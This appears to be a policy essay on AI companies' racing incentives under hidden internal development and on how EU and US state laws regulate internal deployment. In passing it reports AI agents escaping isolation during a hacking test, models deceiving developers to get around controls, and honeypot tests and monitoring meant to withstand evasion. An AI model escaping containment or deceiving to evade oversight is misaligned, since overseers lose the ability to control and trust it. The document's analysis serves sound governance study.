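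The faster AI advances, the more a given lag matters. If the rates in the example are annual, L* is about 19 months, far longer than the weeks or months companies have usually kept models internal so far. But if companies and safety research both progress twice as fast while the hazard and the discount rate stay the same, the lower cutoff rises to 0.2. Companies then gain as much from racing as from pacing, and L* falls to zero. Nobody has estimated these quantities for real companies, so the example can't show whether today's lags are short enough.

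The threat to race is more credible than a regulator's threat to block a release when blocking would badly hurt the regulator. In the middle case, a company that discovers a breach does best to race whatever it believes about its rival's hidden progress, much as the incumbent in Osborne's first game accepts entry whatever it believes about the entrant's preparation. But racing endangers everyone, whereas a fine only transfers money. At a hazard of 0.2 per unit of time, a race lasting five units has a 63 per cent chance of ending in disaster.

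A company may therefore gain by committing to reveal its internal progress before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators as one way to shorten the lag. Outside evidence about chips and power use might also shorten it, at least for large training runs.

### When stopping is permanent

In this model, a company that has paused can start again, and its threat to do so restrains its rival. In *Racing to Ruin*, published two months earlier, stopping is permanent, and both companies develop at full speed until they stop. The danger comes from developing the technology further, so the danger ends when the last company stops. Both companies then continue to earn from what they have built.

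If each company saw immediately when the other stopped, the race would end no later than the point at which a company would stop if it believed that its rival's technology was frozen. A company that stops there knows that the other will see it and stop too. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that the news arrives after a random delay. In their example, profits grow at 0.5 with a company's own progress and shrink at 0.25 with its rival's, the hazard is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. Racing forever is worth 1.18 times a company's current profit, and it is worth 10 times that profit if both stop at once. A company that stops alone, and whose rival never finds out, gets 0.74. If ω is the rate at which the news arrives, stopping first pays when

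ω > (0.1 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5 + 0.25) = 1/15,

which means an average delay of less than 15 units of time. That is a very low standard. A disaster arrives after one unit of time on average, so at that rate the news arrives before the disaster only about one time in sixteen. A joint stop is worth so much that even this small chance is enough.

When news is slower, both companies stop in some equilibria, but racing until disaster is also an equilibrium. Faster news leaves only equilibria in which both stop. Each company would still rather stop second, because it gains on its rival in the meantime. They therefore wait and develop the technology too far, but the excess shrinks as news gets faster.

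Faster news can make things worse if companies also doubt each other's good sense. Suppose each thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is the sort of company that would ever stop. If the average delay in news is more than about 2.3 units of time, the two can still agree to stop on the same day, because waiting to check on the other would take too long. If the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3, checking is quick enough that each company waits for proof before it stops. Neither ever gets the proof, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. If the delay is below about 0.6, a company is willing to stop first and trust that the news will reach its rival in time. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore destroy an agreement that worked, and a regulator that planned to improve monitoring gradually would have reason to worry about the stages in between.

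Permanent stopping is an extreme assumption, since a company that pauses training keeps its chips and its staff. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that if companies could resume, the threat of doing so might support an earlier stop than their model allows, or a longer race. They also consider danger that remains after development stops, as it would if the existing models were themselves dangerous. A company then stops when the proportional gain from further progress is no more than

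(rate at which the hazard is rising) / (discount rate + hazard).

With a discount rate of 0.1 and a hazard rising by 0.1 per unit of time, the right-hand side is 0.5 if the hazard is now 0.1, but only 0.1 if the hazard is now 0.9. A company that gains 0.3 from further progress stops in the first case. In the second it carries on, because it already expects to lose nearly everything. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, greater danger makes restraint easier, because safety research eventually catches up if a company waits. If it never did, the case for waiting would be much weaker.

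### Secret progress and early release

Older work reaches almost the opposite conclusion about secrecy. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, study two firms that each improve an invention and must decide when to patent it. Improvements arrive at random, research costs money as long as it continues, and the firm that patents first does better. With release in place of patenting, the firms resemble two AI companies that keep improving their internal models while each worries that the other will release first.

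If the firms can see each other's progress, each fears coming second and becomes willing to patent a slightly less developed invention to get ahead, which makes the other willing to patent even sooner. When progress is private, each firm knows only that its rival has not yet patented, so the rival's invention must be below the level at which it would patent. For example, if a rival's progress would otherwise be equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and it would patent at 8, then until it patents, its progress is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. This uncertainty makes both firms less afraid of being beaten, and they usually wait longer than they would if everything were public. Their fear does grow with time, and the level at which they are willing to patent gradually falls.

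Hopenhayn and Squintani conclude that secrecy slows the disclosure of inventions and can benefit the competitors, because it brings their timing closer to what they would choose if they shared the profits. Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012) find something similar in *Potential competition in preemption games*, where a firm doesn't know it has a competitor until the competitor moves. Private information there tends to reduce how much profit firms lose by rushing.

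These results suggest that publishing AI companies' internal progress could make them release models sooner and with less testing, like the firms in the model by Choi and colleagues that release early for fear of missing out. The results conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's because the companies in the models can choose different things. Fudenberg and Koh's companies choose how fast to develop, and release follows automatically after the lag. The firms in the patent race can't speed up their research, so they choose only when to reveal it. Real AI companies choose both, so making a rival's progress public might help them agree to develop more slowly but also make an early release harder to resist. A regulator that wanted to encourage transparency between companies would therefore also need a reliable test at release.

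Secrecy in the patent race poses its own problem for a regulator that sees only releases, because a longer wait before release also means a longer period of hidden use. Hopenhayn and Squintani had no reason to include this problem, since an unpatented invention in their model harms nobody.

### Two companies, a known safety level and danger only after release

Several simplifications in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, including the assumption that there are only two companies, make cooperation look easier than it probably is. If each company has a 5 per cent chance of ignoring an understanding, the chance that at least one does so and starts the race is about 10 per cent with two companies and about 26 per cent with six. With six, each company also has to watch five others instead of one, and a secret lead can grow for as long as the slowest of them takes to reveal its progress.

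Another simplification is that both companies always know the level of safety. In reality, no instrument measures it, and even careful observers disagree about where a given model stands, as METR and Anthropic did over Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Two companies that disagree in good faith about how far safety research has come could each think the other had broken the understanding. A company that wanted to race could also exaggerate safety progress.

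Whether pacing can last also depends on g, the rate of safety progress. With g = 0.25 in the example, L* falls from 1.57 to about 0.38. With g = 0.75, the hazard of 0.2 is above the upper cutoff, so pacing can last at any lag. A government might therefore encourage restraint as much by funding safety research as by forcing companies to disclose their progress. However, the model treats g as fixed, whereas some safety research probably needs access to the most capable models. If slowing capability progress also slowed safety progress, pacing would be less attractive.

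The assumption that matters most for hidden development is that a model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its company deploys it. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that this is too simple. Suppose instead that the danger begins as soon as a company has the model, but profits still come only after release. A company that raced in secret would then run the risk for a time L before it earned anything. In the example, racing in secret would be worth at most 2 whatever the lag, compared with 2.5 for pacing. Danger during internal use would make companies more careful, but only if they themselves stood to lose from it.

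The disaster in the model ends both companies' profits, but in practice the losses often fall on others, as in the July break-in, which mainly affected Hugging Face. Harm to outsiders gives neither company a reason to slow down unless a court or regulator makes it pay. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would find it easier to pace if they took such losses into account. Internal use also brings profits, as with the W of 7 in the running example. If profits and danger both began immediately and only the rival's knowledge came late, the original calculation would apply and L* would again be 1.57, provided the rival didn't notice its own losses.

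In the model, the lag is fixed and the same for both companies, but real companies can choose it, and one that permanently keeps its best AI system internal makes the lag infinite. In the middle case, pacing can't continue if a company does this. A rival that hears of the decision has reason to suspect a race, even if the company has been slow and careful.

### Transparency against security

If hidden leads make companies race, revealing progress could help, but it could also make a company speed up when it discovers how far behind it is. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, this is harmless, because a company that is behind always races to catch up and only the leader's capability creates danger. In practice, a company in a hurry may spend less time on testing and security, and a badly secured model can be dangerous even if it is not the most capable. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and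 Koh likewise consider that a second company close to the frontier may add almost as much risk as the leader.

Rival countries could react more violently. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how other governments might respond if they feared that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power through AI. Those governments might attack to prevent it, or develop their own systems more recklessly to keep up. A promise not to exploit such a lead is hard to believe, because power may change what the country can gain by breaking its word, and a later government may have different goals. Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible when other governments are unsure whether the United States will gain such power. Transparency would therefore make reassurance harder if it revealed a large lead, by removing some of that uncertainty, and easier if it showed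 that there was no such lead.

The other danger is that information meant to show compliance also helps a rival. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2020) use this problem to explain why states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though doing so would save both sides money. They argue that monitoring must reveal enough to prove that a state is keeping the agreement, but not so much that it threatens the state's security, and that often no arrangement does both. Their evidence includes negotiations between the superpowers during the Cold War. Their basic model lets only one side arm, but they show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both can, which is closer to the position of two AI developers.

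The same tension appears in the example if monitoring exposes methods worth 10 per cent of the payoff from pacing, and a company avoids this loss by breaking away. Pacing is then worth 2.25 instead of 2.5, and L* falls from 1.57 to about 0.69. Monitoring has to be more than twice as fast, and faster monitoring will probably expose more. If exposure reduces the payoff by 20 per cent, pacing is worth no more than a race and no monitoring is fast enough.

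How much monitoring exposes depends on the technology. The Belfer Center's notice for a seminar by Vaynman, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, explains that information used to monitor an agreement can also reveal a state's other capabilities or possible targets. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that dual-use technology adds a further difficulty, because states want to limit its military uses without giving up valuable civilian ones. This difficulty is acute for AI, because an inspector who examines a training run to assess the model's future capabilities may learn the methods behind both a company's commercial products and a government's military systems.

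The analogy with weapons is limited because a state that knows where its enemy keeps its missiles can destroy them, whereas a company that learns a rival's training method can only copy it. But copying is still dangerous, since it helps the trailing company catch up and gives the leader less reason to delay for the sake of safety.

Companies can reduce the problem by giving detailed evidence to a trusted third party that tells rivals only whether each company is keeping to the agreed pace, not how a company exceeded it. This works only if the third party is allowed to tell them. An assessor bound to silence about internal-only models, as Transluce is at OpenAI, does not help Anthropic learn of OpenAI's progress any sooner. Even a one-word report reveals something about a company's progress, but much less than a training transcript would, and a regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality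 could issue it without the companies' consent.

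## What the law requires before release

By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had passed laws regulating developers of the most capable AI models. All four laws address risks before release to some extent, but none requires a developer to get permission before it trains a model or uses one internally. The laws mostly require developers to write safety plans, summarise risks and report accidents.

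### Four laws compared

California's SB 53 became the model for the other two states. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines a company as a "frontier developer" once it starts training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The definition counts the computation the company intends to use, so it applies from the first day of the run. But the company doesn't have to tell anyone that the run has begun.

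The main duties before release fall on large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliated companies, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, protect the weights of unreleased models and manage internal use. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

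New York's RAISE Act repeats most of this almost word for word. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until they file a disclosure statement. The statement must identify the company, its main owners and three contacts. The Act does not require it to list models or training runs, though the office that receives it can ask for more information. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

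Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues call this the law's main novelty in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

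The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. One way to comply is to follow a Code of Practice, which binds only the companies that sign it. For Illinois, the table below takes the fines from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the reporting deadlines from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and the responsible agency from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

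| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025 for general-purpose models | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Duties before release | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it | Safety framework; internal-use risk summary every three months | The same, plus a disclosure statement before development | Safety framework; internal-use risk summary every three months |
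| Duty at release | Detailed model report | Public transparency report | Public transparency report | Public disclosures |
| Deadline for incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours in urgent cases |
| Who receives reports | European Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
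| Outside check | AI Office can request documents | None | None | Annual independent audit |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

In California and New York, these fines apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report serious incidents, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so. A company that trains a model only for its own use and sells nothing may therefore owe no summaries and face no fines, unless it has a rich affiliate. New York's law doesn't apply to state laboratories, because it covers only nongovernmental organisations and individuals.

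Legislators in California and New York weakened their bills. California's amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and replaced public assessments of internal use with confidential summaries, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York reduced its maximum fines by nine tenths, so that a first violation now costs at most $1 million instead of $10 million and a later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

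### The withdrawn federal rules

For a short time, the US federal government required companies to report earlier than any of the states do. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to make companies report any model they were training or planning to train with more than 10^26 FLOP. They also had to describe how they protected the weights, give the results of safety tests, and report the location and size of very large computing clusters. These duties did not depend on release, so a company planning a model for internal use would have had to report it too.

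In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the order through quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department adopted a final rule. A later executive order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models. It specified no compute threshold and left that decision to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

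Congress could create new federal duties through a bill such as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, but it could also override the state laws. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a weak federal law that preempted it could leave regulators knowing less than they do now.

### Does internal use put a system into service?

The AI Act does not expressly settle whether it covers a system that only its developer uses. Under Article 2(1), the Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and Article 3(11) defines putting into service to include supply "for own use".

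Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) finds four readings of Article 2(1) that would cover internal use. A developer might be putting a system into service when it gives the system to its own staff in the EU, or placing it on the market when it uses the system in its business there. Its staff in the EU might also count as "deployers", the Act's term for those who use a system. A system that runs outside the EU might be covered because staff in the EU use its output.

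All of these readings require a link to the EU. An American developer that kept a system and its output away from European staff could probably avoid the Act even if Apollo is right.

The main objection is that Article 2(1)(a) treats models and systems differently. It covers companies that put systems into service, but it covers general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. A developer could therefore argue that it owes nothing for a model it never sells. Apollo replies that under Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model that staff use for real work nearly always has tools and permissions, which make it part of a system.

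Recital 97 also supplies the best argument against Apollo's reading. It exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer might claim that this exemption covers automated research. But the recital also provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, and a frontier model would normally be above 10^25 FLOP. Apollo therefore seems to have the better case. Recitals only guide interpretation, however, and the boundaries of the Act remain untested, as Kwon and Casper observe.

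Article 2(6), one of two exclusions for research, exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Apollo reads this narrowly, because Recital 25 distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research, and EU chemicals law limits scientific research to small, controlled work. On this reading, a model built to study how models misbehave would be exempt, but one that helps to write the next commercial model would not. Apollo concedes that the Commission could choose a broader definition, which might include research on the scale of the particle accelerator at CERN.

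Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service. Apollo interprets this exclusion as ending when staff start using the system. If a system goes into service only once it has an outside user, the exclusion lasts until release, and months of internal use count as development.

Even under Apollo's reading, neither pre-training nor later refinement triggers the Act. If a developer plans to sell the model, the two-week notice in the table can arrive before a training run ends, because developers usually know in advance how much computation they will use. A developer that plans only internal use could claim that it owes no notice until its staff begin using the model, or that it owes none at all.

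### Three gaps in the coverage of internal use

Kwon and Casper examined the EU and American rules as they stood in January 2026 and found that internal systems could escape oversight even under laws that explicitly mention them. One gap is unclear scope. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to explain in their frameworks how they review risks before deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally", but neither law defines extensive use. It presumably includes a thousand agents writing the company's code for a month but not ten researchers trying a model for an afternoon, and developers decide about the cases in between.

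Another gap is that the rules treat a model as if it stays much the same between assessments. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, but the company decides by its own criteria whether any of the changes was large enough to disclose. If a model improved by 1 per cent a day at some task, no single day's change would look important, but after 60 days the model would be about 80 per cent better. The EU Code requires an update when a developer has reasonable grounds to believe something has "materially undermined" its safety justification. This rule follows changes more closely than a quarterly date does, but the developer still judges whether the threshold has been met.

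Regulators still lack information about developers and their internal systems. California has no register of frontier developers. New York's register will identify the companies but not necessarily their internal systems, and both states receive summaries instead of the test results behind them. In the EU, a company must submit its detailed model report when it places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, the AI Office mainly sees a general description of the company's procedures. Kwon and Casper point out that the problem is circular, because a regulator can demand information only from companies it knows the law covers, and it needs that information to know which companies are covered. By contrast, American nuclear inspectors work on site with live data from the plant, and drug companies submit their trial plans before testing begins.

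The Illinois law, passed after Kwon and Casper finished their analysis, requires an audit that narrows the information gap. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from documents written by developers to independent verification. An auditor can compare a summary with the records behind it, a check that neither New York nor California provides for. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly also requires the framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, so the audit should cover this risk too. But each developer hires its own auditor, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient.

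### What a report on internal use could contain

The state laws don't specify what an internal-use summary must contain. Maheshwari and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, propose a standard report that would suit California, New York and the EU. A developer would first ask whether an internal system is riskier than anything it has released. It could be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained with a method that makes its aims harder to check.

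The developer would ask whether a new system undermines its existing safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to use. It would send the regulator a new or updated case within 14 days if the old one no longer held or if there had been a serious, unforeseen incident. A quarterly report would cover slow changes that never triggered an update.

The safety case would use the three headings from METR's study (means, motive and opportunity) and apply them to employees as well as models. Evidence about a model's means might include the share of the company's own programming tasks that it can complete. For motive, the company might run "honeypot" tests, which give the model an apparent chance to misbehave unobserved. For opportunity, the company would describe the model's permissions and how well the monitoring had withstood attempts to evade it. Maheshwari and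 colleagues expect that, as models improve, arguments based on a lack of means will weaken first.

A developer would have to prove only that using a system internally added little to the risk from publicly available models, not that the system was harmless. It would also have to present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and explain why it had left out any of the usual evidence. A regulator could then treat an unexplained gap in the evidence with suspicion. The standard is sensible, but comparison with public models becomes less reassuring as those models become more dangerous.

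The 14-day deadline may matter more than the format. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it. If quarterly reports were due on random dates, the chance of one being due in those 42 days would be 42/91, or about 46 per cent. A state office could easily have learned of the model from the news. A report due 14 days after internal use began would have arrived four weeks before the announcement. For a model like GPT-4, which OpenAI used internally for about six months, quarterly reports would have been frequent enough.

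Fourteen days is still late if the danger begins on the first day. Anthropic held its 24-hour review before opening Mythos Preview to wide internal use, so it could have sent a short report then. This would have added little delay, and the full safety case could have followed.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, use a different definition, based on what a model does inside the company, whether or not outsiders can also use it. The reports they propose would therefore cover a released model that also generates training data or maintains the developer's computer systems. Among other things, a developer would disclose how long its models work without human guidance, and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. It would report performance on standard tests after each major internal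 update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

### Who would notice a breach?

Large developers in California already have several duties before release, but they decide much of what those duties require. Maheshwari and colleagues note that the state laws set no minimum standard for a framework. California can fine a company for breaking a promise in its framework, such as a promise to isolate its models from the internet, but not for leaving that promise out. This encourages vague frameworks, because each promise a company adds is another it can be fined for breaking.

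The duty to report incidents is also narrow. In California and New York, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from what the law defines as a catastrophic risk. Nobody died in the break-in at Hugging Face, and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

The break-in might still qualify under a provision on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during a test of hacking ability, and it is debatable whether they deceived anyone. So even if both laws had been in force, the company might not have had to tell either state. In the EU, the Code fits such a case better because it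 requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches even if the model is never released.

Deadlines also depend on the event they are counted from. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York allows 72 hours from when a developer knows enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) highlights this difference. The New York rule gives companies less room to postpone a formal conclusion, but it wouldn't help when staff see the warning signs and don't understand them, as happened at OpenAI in May and June.

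None of the state laws sets up the kind of compute monitoring described earlier, so q, the chance of early detection, depends mainly on employees and on victims who trace an attack. Illinois's annual audits will raise the chance of discovery after the event, but they will raise q less, because a 90-day training run can begin and end between two of them.

Reports from employees are therefore important, and the laws differ in how they protect the people who make them. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger, even when the company has broken no rule. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations, but it may not cover reports of lawful dangers. Suppose that 100 people know about a dangerous but lawful project, and only 20 of them have the special protection. If each protected person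 has a one in a thousand chance of reporting it and the others stay silent, the chance that the state receives a report is about 2 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent if all 100 were equally likely to report it. Kwon and Casper found no comparable protection in the RAISE Act, but Illinois does protect employees who raise safety concerns.

### Fines and the cost of a training run

The illustrative training run in the first section cost about $430 million. California's largest fine for one violation, $1 million, is about 0.2 per cent of that. If the $430 million corresponds to the development cost of 4 in the running example, the fine corresponds to about 0.01, and the example's sanction of 15 corresponds to about $1.6 billion. These conversions are illustrative, but the fine is so far below the sanction that more exact figures would hardly change the comparison.

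In the same example, careless internal use brings the developer a profit of 3, or about $320 million, so a $1 million fine would not deter it even if discovery were certain. Fines for repeated violations add up slowly. If each missed quarterly summary counted as a separate violation, a developer that sent none for a year could owe $4 million in California and $10 million each in New York and Illinois. The total of $24 million is less than 6 per cent of the cost of the run.

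Small fines can still enforce cheap duties. If a breach has a 10 per cent chance of coming to light, a $1 million fine gives a company a financial reason to comply when compliance costs less than $100,000. That may be enough to get a company to write a summary, but not to take the precautions in the example, which would cost about $215 million. The state laws are fairly consistent, since they require documents and set penalties suited to that requirement. They would not induce a developer to spend large sums on safety unless it already wanted to.

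The EU can fine companies much more. A developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion could owe 3 per cent of it, or $600 million, which is more than the run cost and equals a sanction of about 5.6 in the example's terms. If hidden use is discovered only after the developer has taken the benefits, it stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches 3/5.6, or about 54 per cent. A developer with no sales would face a fine of at most €15 million, roughly 4 per cent of the run's cost. The EU's fines are therefore heaviest for companies with large public businesses, which are also the easiest for a regulator to watch.

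Bad publicity may hurt a company more than any of these fines. A state lawsuit can frighten customers and investors, and evidence that the company lied about its safety practices could support other claims against it. This damage is hard to estimate, and it also depends on somebody discovering the breach.

Giving the regulator power to stop the work is an alternative to raising the fines. In the example, a regulator with that power needs almost no fine if q is at least 43 per cent. SB 53 doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services halt a run or suspend internal use. If the state discovered a dangerous project in its second month, it could sue over a missing document while the project continued.

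### The case against earlier duties

The strongest practical objection to imposing duties earlier is that research constantly changes direction. Developers make many experimental versions of a model and discard most of them. If each version needed a safety case, staff would spend time documenting models nobody would use, and might avoid experiments that would have made later models safer. Kwon and Casper accept that a narrow exemption for research could discourage useful work, and that a broad one would let companies call almost anything research. A report written early in training may also have little value, because nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do.

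Proportionate rules can reduce this burden. Under the IAPS proposal, a developer reports only on its riskiest internal systems and can reuse recent tests. But the number of models above a fixed threshold will grow. Crowell & Moring cite a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful in mid-2026. Levi and colleagues also warn of a patchwork of state laws, but Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to amount to a national standard. The second view seems more accurate, at least for the summaries, since one well-designed report could serve all three states.

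Earlier reports also give more people access to valuable secrets. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that details of a model's origins or of how a company divides its computing power could reveal a new training run long before release. If the public learned that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research, rivals might speed up in response. A description of the safeguards against insiders could help an insider get around them, so Maheshwari and colleagues would put it in a separate confidential annex.

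California and New York exempt internal-use reports from their public records laws and restrict which officials can read them. But both can pass the reports to other government bodies, which then have to protect their copies too. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public only summaries, delaying sensitive details, and sharing the rest with regulators or trusted assessors. They admit that this doesn't protect a company from a regulator that dislikes what it reads. This exposure is a drawback for the company, but it is also one of the main reasons for having the report.

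Legislators may write rules before anyone understands the risks well enough. A compute threshold can become outdated, and a detailed testing requirement could commit companies to methods that stop working. California partly addresses this by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend updates to the main definitions every year from January 2027. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered and whether companies can tell before training begins that they will be covered. The recommendations take effect only if the legislature acts on them, whereas New York's regulator can make rules itself.

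Uncertainty about the risks is a good argument against detailed rules but a weaker one against early notice, because a developer can state the date, size and location of a training run without knowing how dangerous the model will be. The notice would take a few hours to write. New York may not need a new law to require it, because the state's office decides what the disclosure statement must contain, and developers have to file a new statement whenever that information changes materially.
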